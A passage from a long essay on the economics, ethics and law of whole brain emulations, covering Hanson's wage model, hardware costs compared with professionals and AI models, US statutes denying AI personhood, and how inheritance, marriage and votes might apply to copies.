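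By the same reasoning she agrees to the next copy, and the one after that, until the growing supply of contract lawyers has pushed the wage down to the lowest she would accept. Every other contract lawyer, emulated or not, then has to match her price or leave the trade. Wages would fall even if most people refused to be copied on such terms, because the few who accept can fill all the jobs.

*The Age of Em* goes further, predicting that wages would fall to "near the full cost of the computer hardware needed to run em brains", in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. Talent would earn almost no premium, since copies of the best lawyer would be as plentiful as copies of any other worker. Employers who now economise on lawyers because janitors are cheaper would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

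In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson gave a formula for the wage in each type of job. It is the sum of three parts:

- the rent and running cost of the hardware
- the cost of training, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

At today's prices the hardware for an emulation with all its synapses costs $100,000 an hour, so 1,000 subjective hours of training in real time would cost $100 million. If one copy then worked for 10,000 hours, training would add $10,000 to the cost of each hour of work. If a hundred copies each worked that long, training would add $100 an hour.

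At first, wages might have to be far above hardware costs to attract a competitor. Scanning a second person might cost $1 billion, and nobody would spend that to enter a trade in which wages only just covered hardware. The first person copied in a trade might therefore have no emulated rival for years. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the hardware cost by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and researchers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. At $1 billion each, those scans would cost $1 trillion, so his estimate applies to a later period than the first few years.

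### What the model takes for granted

Hanson's result holds only if copies are cheap to run, their owners are free to add more, enough people are willing to be copied, and no other machine can do the work better.

If many owners start copies at once, they bid up the price of hardware, so how fast wages fall depends on how fast factories can make chips, and on the supply of everything else workers need. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the standard argument that wages fall if the number of workers grows much faster than the stock of other equipment, because each extra worker then adds less to output. Caplan, in a longer critique for Econlib (2016), thinks that zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would keep such an economy from growing anywhere near as fast as Hanson predicts.

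Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents another model that suits expensive emulations better. In it, costly machines do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. Human wages rise at first, because the machines make the remaining human work more productive, but can fall later, once machines do most jobs.

Owners might not be free to add copies. In 1994 Hanson suggested that a family of copies could limit its own numbers to keep its price up, and that governments might forbid or tax copying. He thought a ban would only delay copying unless it was worldwide, and in *The Age of Em* he adds that a worldwide limit would require strong surveillance. That seems too pessimistic for the first emulations, because there are few places to hide an instance as long as it needs 50,000 connected chips.

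Hanson accepts that few people who would make productive emulations would now work at subsistence wages. He expects investors to look for the exceptions, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Caplan replies that investors would then choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", so Hanson's predictions from ordinary human behaviour would be mostly wrong. This is a good objection to Hanson's picture of emulation society, but such workers would push wages down even faster. The objection applies less to the first emulations, because a project that needs a terminally ill volunteer with a healthy brain can't be very choosy about temperament as well.

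Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't drive emulations with pain and threats, as Stalin's regime did with its nuclear scientists. Hanson replied on Econlib that he had never ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, since most people in history were not, even under strong competition. In *The Age of Em* he argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. This argument holds only once wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware. If hardware is cheap while only a few people have been scanned, an emulation's work could be worth far more than the rent on its hardware, and an owner who paid no wages would keep the difference.

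### How far prices have to fall

The 2026 memo compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. An emulation running in real time on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much. If the same chips could run it at five times real time, each hour of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as the professional's. An emulation that keeps all its synapses runs on 50,000 chips and costs 500 times as much as the professional in real time, or 250 times as much at twice that speed.

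The table shows how many years hardware prices would have to fall, at two rates, to close these gaps if professional fees stayed the same. The slower rate is the historical one for supercomputer memory, about a hundredfold in 15 years. The faster one is the 2008 roadmap's tenfold improvement every five years.

| Emulation | Cost per subjective hour | Multiple of $200 | Years at the memory rate | Years at the roadmap's rate |
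|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, real time | $40,000 | 200 | 17 | 12 |
| 20,000 chips, five times real time | $8,000 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 50,000 chips, real time | $100,000 | 500 | 20 | 13 |
| 50,000 chips, twice real time | $50,000 | 250 | 18 | 12 |

The memory rate is the better guide, because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. But even that rate may overstate how quickly the 40-fold gap will close, because the gap depends on a speed that today's memory bandwidth probably can't support. Bandwidth per chip has grown only 1.6-fold every two years. If the price of bandwidth fell at the same rate, closing the gap would take about 16 years.

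The memo also counts every hour of running as an hour of work. An emulation that sleeps and rests needs two or three hours of hardware time for each hour worked, whereas clients don't pay for a human professional's sleep. Allowing for this adds another two to four years at the memory rate.

Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is a little over 20 years away. If memory keeps getting cheaper at the historical rate, running an emulation in real time would by then cost roughly as much as hiring a professional. So if scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, emulations could compete with human professionals almost as soon as they exist.

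If hardware is the last required technology to arrive, the first emulations will be far too expensive for ordinary work. Suppose that emulation needs a finer model than expected and the first instance costs $1 million an hour to run. If that price fell at the same rate as memory prices, it would take another 27 years to reach $200 an hour.

### Work that could pay sooner

Hanson thought that early emulations would suit work that needs only crude eyes and fingers, such as writing novels or doing mathematics, and that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. An emulation without long-term plasticity couldn't write novels or do mathematics either. Until its price falls to the $200 that a professional charges, an emulation that can learn must also offer something that clients can't get from living people.

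An early emulation might have knowledge that nobody else has. The memo calculates the extra cost "over hiring the same person", but that person is dead once the scan is done. Suppose the only engineer who fully understood an old reactor had been scanned. At $100,000 an hour, the reactor's operator might pay $4 million for forty hours of consultation to avoid a rebuild. The work would soon run out, though, because younger engineers would write down the answers. The fees could cover the running costs for a while, but hardly a scan costing billions.

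Speed could also be worth paying for. At twice real time, an emulation that worked half of its subjective hours would do 24 hours of work a day, three times as much as a person on an eight-hour day. At five times real time it would do 60, but the machine would cost $2.4 million a day. Most urgent jobs can be divided among several people for much less, so the price could be justified only for problems that one person has to hold in mind all at once, such as a fault in a huge program that only its author understands. Hanson points out another limit, which is that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, nearly all of whom would at first run at human speed.

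An emulation's first job would most likely be as a research subject. Researchers would need to know whether it could remember, learn and feel as the original did, and would have to rely on the emulation's own reports for much of this. A thousand hours of tests would cost $100 million, or 2.5% as much as a $4 billion scan, and would be worth doing even if the emulation never earned anything.

Emulations could also serve as subjects in medical research. Scott Alexander, reviewing *The Age of Em* for Slate Star Codex in 2016, imagines randomised trials on thousands of copies of one person. Researchers could mimic a drug's effect in a single region of the brain and restore a saved copy if the mind were damaged. Ordinary trials need many subjects partly because people differ, but two copies started from the same snapshot would differ only in the treatment and any chance divergence afterwards.

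But the model has to include the chemistry that the drug acts on. The moderate scenario leaves out neuromodulators, so its emulations would be useless for testing most psychiatric drugs. The emulation would also be a person undergoing the experiment. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill.

### Starting every task fresh

An hour of an emulation's work would cost less if the owner didn't also have to pay for hours of rest. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the snapshot in which it works best. Whenever a short task comes up, the owner starts a copy from that snapshot and deletes the copy when the task is done. For a longer job, the emulation first reads the background material, and the owner then takes a new snapshot and starts a copy from it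 for each part of the work. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks of under an hour.

Alexander's example is an emulated surgeon who does five operations a day and doesn't need to remember them. The surgeon sleeps for one night, and the owner saves a snapshot in the morning. When the surgeon gets tired, it finishes its current operation, and the owner deletes it and starts again from the rested snapshot. The owner could likewise reuse a snapshot taken after a single good holiday.

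Most of the gain comes from eliminating sleep and leisure, and cutting out short breaks adds little. According to figures Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by about 1% a minute, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day. Any further gain would have to come from taking the snapshot at an unusually good moment, which could help a great deal with creative work and probably less with routine work.

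An emulation that is reset forgets whatever it learned on the job. When a commenter on Econlib proposed switching workers off after each task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A reset lawyer could read notes about each client, but an hour of reading at the start of every eight-hour shift would take up an eighth of it.

Resets may matter most for early emulations because of their faults. If the rules for long-term plasticity are slightly wrong, an emulation might become less healthy or less like the original the longer it runs. Restoring a snapshot every few hours would stop these changes from building up. It would also keep the emulation from having a life longer than its shift.

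### Would copies form superorganisms?

Many people would object to being deleted at the end of a shift. Shulman argues that emulations who don't object would have such an advantage that they would take over the market. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some might be ready because they believe that they survive in any sufficiently similar copy. Others might think of death as a soldier does, and find it easier to accept because another copy would continue their projects.

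Besides resetting its copies, a superorganism could try out teaching methods on thousands of them, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test a snapshot thoroughly for loyalty, then delete each copy before its values could change. An improved emulation that copied itself freely would drive down its own wage and never recover the cost of the experiments that produced it, but members of a superorganism would limit their numbers without needing a patent or a court.

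If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage of emulations that gets 20% more work out of each chip can pay more for chips than its rivals can. Competition for chips would then push the price of hardware above what the rivals earn, and they could no longer pay to keep running.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain and seldom needed. Both evolution and business have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that adapt to different tasks come to want different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that avoids this by always going back to one template loses much of its capacity to innovate, and a template that is good on average will be worse at each task than a specialist. Human minds have also long been under pressure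 to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other people's copies, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same emulation would cost little more. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one highly trained template would find it easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for this to extend to much larger groups.

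Hanson and Shulman both expect short-lived copies of a few people to do much of the work, and both expect selection for people who accept that. They disagree about whether the copies need to be devoted to each other or only to keep their agreements. Hanson is more convincing about large groups, where differences in experience accumulate. But his contracts work less well for very short-lived copies, because the person who accepts the terms does so for a copy who will soon have nothing to gain from keeping them. Either someone has to enforce the contract or the copy has to be willing to keep it, which brings back some of Shulman's argument.

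Neither outcome is likely in the first few years. Lineages can't outbid each other until many of them exist and their work at least covers the cost of their hardware. At today's prices, an owner who reset an emulation would do so because of the hardware bill.

### If AI comes first

Hanson's 1994 argument begins with a section called "If A.I. Is Hard". There would be little reason to pay for an emulated worker if people could build machines as capable as themselves from scratch. *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. Hanson based this on informal conversations with AI researchers, who typically told him that their own field had come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total.

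Alexander objected in his Slate Star Codex review that surveys of hundreds of researchers had put human-level AI less than 50 years away, sooner than Hanson's guess of about a century for emulations. He added that engineers usually get a machine to work before anyone understands the biology. They built cars without copying muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings.

Developments in the ten years since then have supported Alexander's view. Language models now write software, draft contracts and answer technical questions, while nobody has produced a convincing emulation of a worm. For example, the appendices that Claude wrote for the 2026 memo contain much useful hardware analysis and some mistakes. An expert still needs to check work like that, but a living expert can do so for $200 an hour.

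The memo compares the cost of writing 2,000 words. A language model would use about 3,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which providers measure text), which cost a few cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. The gap is smaller for difficult work, because the best models may produce a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. But even if a model used a million tokens, the text would cost $10 to $30, while four hours of emulation would cost $160,000.

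The memo also compares running an emulation with running AI models on the same chips. A current AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 H100s in the memo's central estimate for an emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of the model. The 50,000 chips needed for an emulation with all its synapses could run about 3,000 to 6,000. If future models need 100 chips each, those 50,000 chips could still run 500 instances.

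Cheaper hardware would therefore let emulations catch up with human professionals but not with AI, because it would lower the price of AI too. Compression might help more, but AI developers can use the same methods, and they don't have to preserve a particular person's memories and habits. According to the memo, the brain is a poor starting point for cheap labour, since it evolved under severe physical limits and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

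AI could still stall before it matches people in every kind of work, or governments could agree to stop its development. The memo treats such a ban as the best case for emulations. Emulations would then compete only with people and whatever AI remained legal, and the break-even dates above would apply. But a government frightened enough to stop AI might not welcome minds that anyone with the file could copy.

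### When only one person will do

Some clients would still pay for emulations even if AI were cheap, because they want a particular person. A family might want to talk to a dead parent, readers might want another novel by the same author, and a company might want its founder's judgement in a dispute about what she had meant to build. AI trained on someone's letters could imitate any of these people, but it would have the same false memories as the diary-trained model, so its low price would not persuade clients who care about the difference.

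People might also want emulations for their human values, or because they trust them more than AI with an important decision. The memo gives reasons to doubt both. Researchers can already interview living people about their values, and living people assisted by AI can supervise other AI systems. A person also might not stay trustworthy after waking up as software. In all these cases, the emulation also has to be accurate. A slightly inaccurate one might seem permanently drunk, which would make it worse than useless to a family or a court.

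Hanson's wage model also applies to competition among copies of the same person. Any copy of the novelist can write the next novel, so if her copies compete freely, each will earn little more than the cost of its hardware. If they agree to limit their numbers, or if one owner controls the file, whoever sets the limit can charge as much as readers will pay.

### What would an emulation earn?

In Hanson's 1994 scenario, a copy borrows the money for its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. Suppose the first emulation also owed the cost of its scan. At 5% interest, the interest on a $4 billion debt would be about $23,000 for every hour of the year. That is more than a hundred times what the $200-an-hour professional charges, so a single instance could never repay the debt. A thousand instances sharing it would each owe about $23 an hour in interest.

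Copying affects profit just as much. If hardware were a thousand times cheaper, an emulation would cost $100 an hour to run. If it did professional work worth $200 an hour around the clock, with resets instead of sleep, it would earn a surplus of $876,000 a year. A thousand instances would earn $876 million a year, enough to pay for a $4 billion scan in under five years, before interest. They would do the work of about 4,400 people working 2,000 hours a year each, too few to lower wages in a large profession. The table compares this case with the others.

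| Situation | What the work earns | Who could live on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware arrives last | Much less than the machine costs | Nobody. The emulation depends on its sponsor. |
| Cheap hardware, few people scanned, no equivalent AI | Much more than the machine costs | Whoever controls the file, and the emulation if it has a share |
| Cheap hardware, many people scanned, no equivalent AI | Up to about four times the hardware cost, by Hanson's estimate | Each instance, modestly. Owners of hardware and other assets do better. |
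| AI does the same work more cheaply | Less than the hardware costs, except where clients want that person | Emulations with savings, family support or public funding |

In the last case, an emulation would need wealth instead of a job. Dourado notes in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that anyone who owns no capital in Hanson's scenario lives at subsistence level. An emulation's subsistence cost is its hardware bill. At a 5% return, running continuously would require about $17.5 billion in capital at today's hardware prices, or $1.8 million if hardware were 10,000 times cheaper. Many people leave estates of about $1.8 million, but an emulation could live on one only if the law let it inherit from the person it was copied from.

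## Would the law treat an emulation as a person, and each copy as another?

Under present law an emulation could not inherit, because only a legal person can, and a computer program isn't one. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found no court or government that had recognised an AI as a person, with one exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced, probably as a publicity stunt, that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen.

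The donor is legally dead. American states generally define death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain, and a donor whose brain has been cut into thin sections meets both tests. The definition refers to the organ itself, which weakens the argument that the brain's functions have resumed on a computer.

The procedure might also kill the donor. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2018) published a scenario in which doctors offer a patient with dementia "euthanasia by vascular perfusion with glutaraldehyde", or pumping a chemical fixative through the blood vessels. Where euthanasia is illegal, this would be homicide even if the patient had asked for it. American states that allow assisted dying require patients to take the drug themselves, which rules out a pump operated by a surgeon.

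### A dead donor and a file

Whoever owns the drives owns the physical copy of the state file. Copyright protects original expression, and a faithful record of someone's synapses contains little of it, so the holder would probably have to rely on secrecy and contracts to keep others from using the data.

The emulation's own work would have weak protection too. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an AI cannot be an author. If the same rule applied to an emulated novelist, anyone could reprint her new book without paying. In China the rights might go to her owner. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021) describes a Shenzhen court case that gave the rights in a program's stories to Tencent, which had created the program.

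The JURIST commentary is mainly about *Upload*, a television comedy in which a dying man on a hospital trolley accepts a company's terms of service and so gives up his right to own property or make contracts. In California, unequal bargaining power isn't enough to void such an agreement, because the terms must also be overly harsh or one-sided. A court that didn't regard the emulation as a person couldn't find the terms harsh to anyone.

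Data protection law gives the dead donor little help. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers only living people and leaves data about the dead to member states. Her husband is alive, and the file holds a great deal about him from her memory, so he might have a better claim over it than she does.

A donor could leave money for her emulation's upkeep, but not to the emulation itself. Trusts for pets are the nearest precedent. American states let people set aside money for an animal's care and name someone to spend it, even though the animal can't own anything. A similar trust could pay for an emulation's hardware if the law allowed it.

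Experiments on an emulation might not need the approval that experiments on a living volunteer would. American federal regulations define a human subject as a living individual, but the donor is dead and the emulation isn't legally an individual. A university could still insist on a review, and it would be sensible to do so.

### Statutes that deny personhood to AI

Several American states have passed or considered laws against recognising AI as a person. The wording could apply to emulations, although the sponsors were worried about other things, including rivers, farm animals and robot sex workers. In Tennessee, the concerns included AI chief executives and an attempt to run a chatbot for office in Wyoming, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

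| State | Status | Relevant exclusions | Would they cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | Probably |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | Probably |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware, any machine | Yes |
| Ohio | Bill, pending in June 2026 | Software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly |

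The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making agency in the state from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, anything on a list of eleven items. It defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens, which an emulation presumably isn't, because it has no cells. But the definition matters only for the last item on the list, "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and taxonomic domains are groups of organisms. The ban therefore covers an emulation only if it counts as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, neither of which the statute defines. A court would probably follow ordinary usage and call a thinking computer program AI, though the emulation's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is natural and merely copied.

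Idaho's wording leaves more room to treat an emulation as a person. AI and the other listed things "shall not be granted personhood", but the statute doesn't mention recognising personhood that already exists. If the emulation is the same person as the donor, Idaho would only be continuing to recognise her status, not granting it. The drafters don't seem to have considered such cases. The first version covered "animals", and its sponsor added "nonhuman" within a week, apparently because "animals" included people.

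Tennessee law would almost certainly not treat an emulation as a person. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes any software program, and an emulation is a software program by definition. Orrick, a law firm that follows AI legislation, reports that the law also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person".

Ohio's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Its definition uses the word "simulating". A lawyer might object that an emulation isn't a simulation, but few judges would likely accept that distinction.

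The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts nine states with such laws or bills, but fewer have enacted one. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2, but High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that it stalled in the Senate.

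A later legislature could repeal any of these laws or make an exception for emulations. The Regulatory Review proposes a clause that would end such a law after ten years unless legislators renewed it. With that clause, a law passed in 2026 would come up for renewal twice before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation. Courts could also strike the laws down. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls Utah's law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

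Companies might offer a way round the bans, since those in Idaho and Utah don't affect corporate personhood. A company could own an emulation's file, rent hardware to run it and sue anyone who damaged it. The emulation might even run the company, but somebody else would have to own the shares.

### The case for personhood and the replies

Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Ships and corporations can be persons, so a legislature could add emulations without deciding whether they feel anything. On the bundle theory, personhood is a collection of separate rights and duties, and an entity can have some without the others. The bundle theory suits emulations better, because the reasons for forbidding their torture differ from the reasons for giving them a vote.

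One argument for personhood is psychological continuity with the donor. The emulation remembers her life, cares about the same people and intends to finish what she started. Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, compares emulation to a prosthesis. Someone with an artificial arm, or an implant in place of damaged brain tissue, is still a legal person, so he thinks someone whose whole brain is artificial should be too.

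The comparison fits gradual replacement better than a scan after death. It also conflates whether the emulation is a person with whether it is the same person as the donor. The emulation could be a person without being the donor, just as a newborn child is a person without being either of its parents. Being a person would be enough to give it a right not to be tortured, but to keep the donor's house it would also have to be the same person as her.

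A second argument is that an emulation functions in the same way as a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, defend the principle that if two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference what they are made of or how they came to exist. They allow that many digital minds may be so unlike ours that treating them differently would be fair, but that reason doesn't apply to emulations, which are close copies of human minds.

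Sceptics can accept the principle and still deny that an emulation has any conscious experience. The philosopher John Searle compared computer models of the mind to a simulated rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. No test of behaviour could settle the matter, since an accurate emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. The evidence for consciousness would still be stronger for an emulation than for a language model, because an emulation would reproduce the processes that lead a person to describe their experiences, while a language model has learned from human writing how people describe them.

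The third argument is caution. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. A similar level of doubt about emulations would justify some protection, because a court that wrongly treats an emulation as a thing permits slavery and killing. Wrongly treating one as a person is a much smaller error, since it only keeps some hardware running longer than necessary.

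That comparison holds for a handful of emulations. With thousands, mistakenly granting personhood could divert a lot of public money and give political power to whoever controlled the files. The ease of making emulations is therefore a good reason to limit copying or withhold particular rights, such as the vote, but not to permit cruelty to the instances already running.

Doubt about how accurately an emulation copies its donor is a weaker reason to deny it legal personhood than it seems. People with severe brain damage keep their legal personhood, and even a faulty emulation may be someone who can suffer. But early emulations might have faulty memories or a changed temperament, and a court should hesitate before giving such an emulation the donor's property.

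Muzyka considers two kinds of protection short of personhood. The law could treat an emulation like human remains, which nobody may desecrate, or like livestock, which people may own and use but not abuse. He thinks lawmakers might well choose the livestock option, because the lawyers of his day tied personhood to having a human body and human parents. Livestock status would at least outlaw the worst treatment while courts argued about the rest, but it would also let an owner keep an adult human mind at work without pay.

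### Pausing, deletion and consent

Researchers will almost certainly emulate animals before humans, and *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) discusses both. Nobody will know for certain whether an emulated mouse can suffer, so Sandberg proposes judging its treatment by analogy with a real mouse. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse" is present in pinching a simulated one. Gizmodo reports that he has also suggested virtual painkillers for virtual mice.

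According to Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's release about the paper, human emulations raise questions such as what would count as "killing" and "reviving" one, and what legal status parallel copies would have.

Pausing an emulation is like giving someone a general anaesthetic, which does no harm if the person agrees and wakes up as planned. Doctors need consent except in an emergency, and someone who kept a patient unconscious for five years to save money would go to prison. If emulations were persons, an owner who paused one against its will would be doing much the same.

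Deleting an emulation is not exactly like killing a human, because the loss depends on what snapshots or other copies exist. If someone deletes an instance an hour after its last snapshot, an hour of experience is lost. If the last snapshot is ten years old, ten years of memories and relationships are lost, though someone who remembers the donor's earlier life could still be started from it. If there is no snapshot or other copy, everything is lost. Homicide law covers death but has no scale for partial loss, so legislators would need new offences for the cases in between.

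Shulman and Bostrom worry about owners who continually delete minds and replace them with more productive ones. A human child takes many years to replace an adult, but a copy could start working at once on the same hardware. Many digital minds might therefore be as mature as adults and able to live for centuries, yet last only hours. If dying young is a great misfortune for someone who could have lived long, these minds might have an especially strong claim to more time or other compensation.

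Consent is also difficult because a donor who agrees to be scanned and studied can't know what life as a program would be like. Living research volunteers can usually withdraw at any time, but an emulation that wants to withdraw can't return to its old body. The consent form should therefore specify whether researchers must stop the tests, pause the emulation or delete it on request.

If an emulation refused an experiment, the researchers could also cheat by restoring a snapshot from before the question and asking again more persuasively until an instance agreed. That instance would not remember the earlier refusals. A rule could make the first refusal binding on the researchers for every instance started from that snapshot. This would remove the temptation, provided that someone outside the project kept the records.

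### Three instances of one woman

Suppose Ana, the emulation in the earlier example of copying, came from a woman with a $600,000 house, a $200,000 debt, a husband called Ben and a vote. Three instances of Ana are now running. Under present law, the woman's estate repays the debt from the value of the house, and whoever her will names gets the remaining $400,000. Ben is a widower, and election officials remove her name from the register.

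If the law recognised emulations as persons, it could treat all three instances as one person, treat each as a new person, or choose a single heir to the donor's legal position. The table is for a case in which the second instance commits a fraud a month after the three start running.

| | One person | Three new persons | One heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | All three are one owner | Goes to whoever the will names | The heir keeps it |
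| Debt | The lender can collect from any of them | The estate repays it | The heir owes it |
| Marriage | Ben is married to all three | Ended when the donor died | Ben is married to the heir |
| The fraud | All three are guilty | The second instance is guilty | The second instance is guilty |
| Votes | One between them | Three | One, cast by the heir |

Treating the three instances as one person would work if the copies ran for an hour and then ended, but it becomes unworkable as they grow apart. One instance could sell the house while another was letting it to a tenant. Each could borrow $50,000 in the name of all three. Ben couldn't divorce the second instance and stay married to the first. Worst of all, two instances could go to prison for a fraud that the third had committed without their knowledge.

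If each instance is a new person, only the one who commits a crime is punished for it, but none is responsible for what the donor did before the scan. Suppose she had stolen money and hidden it the week before. All three instances would remember where it was, but none of them would legally be the thief. A dying person with large debts could likewise spend everything, have herself emulated, and start again owing nothing.

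A will that left the house to "my emulations" would cause trouble too. Three instances would get about $133,000 each after the debt was paid, but if someone started a fourth before the estate was settled, each share would fall to $100,000. A careful lawyer would name the instances or set a cutoff date.

Choosing one heir avoids most of these disputes and would be the easiest rule to administer. But it leaves two people who remember buying the house and marrying Ben with no claim to the house or the marriage. If all three started at the same moment, nothing about them would justify picking one over the others, so the donor would have to choose in advance or leave it to chance.

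Muzyka proposes some arrangements for an emulation that exists alongside its living original. The emulation could stay paused until the original dies. It could spend three to five years under the original's guardianship, like an adolescent, and then become an independent adult. Or it could count from the start as an adult descendant, with the same surname and a different first name. He rejects making the emulation subordinate until the original dies, because that would give it a motive to murder the original.

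A destructive scan leaves no living original, but the heir could act as guardian to the other instances. Muzyka notes that a fixed term is flawed because the emulation of a five-year-old would become an adult while the original was ten. Speed would cause another problem, since an emulation running at five times real time would live through 25 subjective years during a five-year guardianship.

The best answer is probably to treat the instances as one person for everything before they split and as separate people afterwards. The three would jointly own the house and owe the debt, and each would be solely responsible for what it did later. They could easily share money or a fine for the donor's theft, but not a prison sentence, because if each instance served three years, they would serve nine years in total for one crime. Marriage can't be divided either. The law could end it at the split and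 let Ben and any willing instance marry again, which Muzyka thinks emulations should be free to do. A Missouri House of Representatives bill, *HB 1769*, would bar any AI system from being a spouse.

Even a generous inheritance would not last long. At today's prices, $400,000 would run one instance for four hours. If hardware were 10,000 times cheaper, the same sum would run all three for about a year and a half.

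### Votes and limits on copying

If every instance had a vote, anyone with an emulation's file and enough hardware could create voters. With hardware 10,000 times cheaper than today's, running a copy for one election day would cost $240. Ten thousand copies would cost $2.4 million and need a quarter of one percent of the world's AI chips, if those chips were still worth as much in total as they are today. Requiring voters to have been running for a month would raise the cost to $72 million, which could still be worth paying in a close national election.

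Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if human beings could duplicate themselves at will. They expect countries would change their constitutions so that nobody could win by making the most copies. One of their proposals would require people who copy themselves to share their voting power with the copies. Under that rule, Ana's three instances would each have a third of a vote.

Dividing one vote among the copies works well at first but less well later. An instance that had lived independently for twenty years would still have only a third of a vote, and its share might shrink again if one of the others copied itself. Granting a full vote after a long enough separate life would be fairer, but it would also let owners create voters by making copies and waiting. Unauthorised copies would have to be excluded from the count, or a thief could dilute Ana's vote to almost nothing by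 running a thousand copies of her.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest limits on copying itself. They compare it to using a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think any society with such a machine would restrict its use, since parents could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. The society might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits.

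A bond that covered an emulation's running costs indefinitely would be $17.5 billion at today's prices, or $1.8 million with hardware 10,000 times cheaper. Requiring this bond would restrict copying to the rich, but it would also prevent anyone from starting a life and then running out of money to continue it. A government lottery for permits would be fairer between rich and poor, but it would not ensure that running costs were covered. Either rule would be fairly easy to enforce while very few data centres could run an emulation.

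Much of Shulman and Bostrom's concern is about a later period, when digital minds cost less to support than people. They argue that if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, it would be hard to justify giving it to the person. They add that as the number of digital minds grew, an equal basic income for everyone could fall below what a human needs to live on. An early emulation, by contrast, would cost about $88,000 a year to run even after a 10,000-fold fall in prices. That is more than most people live on, so it would not be hard for a government to refuse to pay for it.

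They also discuss creating digital minds that reliably support certain privileges for humans, and ask whether this would be any better than genetically engineering children to hold particular views. Doing this to an emulation would mean altering the values of someone who already had her own. A sponsor could avoid that by scanning only people who already held the views it wanted. Those emulations would hold the views sincerely, but the sponsor would still have chosen who the voters were.

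### A right to life on rented hardware

Even if a country recognises Ana as a person and treats deleting her as murder, she still needs 50,000 chips that belong to someone else. If she can't pay the $100,000 an hour to run on them, the cloud company can stop the machine without deleting anything. It will say that it has ended a service rather than killed her. Present law would support it, just as it lets a landlord evict a tenant who has nowhere to go and a utility cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

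A full snapshot of Ana would cost another $80,000 a month to keep in the cloud. In *Upload*, as JURIST points out, the customers are the living relatives, and a dead man's existence ends when they cancel the subscription. Ana's existence could also end if Ben stopped paying, her trust ran out of money, or the cloud company went bankrupt and its creditors seized the drives.

*Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, argues that such vulnerability is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. That seems right, because even a kind host may be unable to afford to provide hardware for free. A law could require hosts to give notice and save a snapshot before stopping any emulation, and to hand the file to a public archive if nobody paid. The archive could keep the smaller 2-petabyte file on hardware that costs no more than an hour of running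 her.

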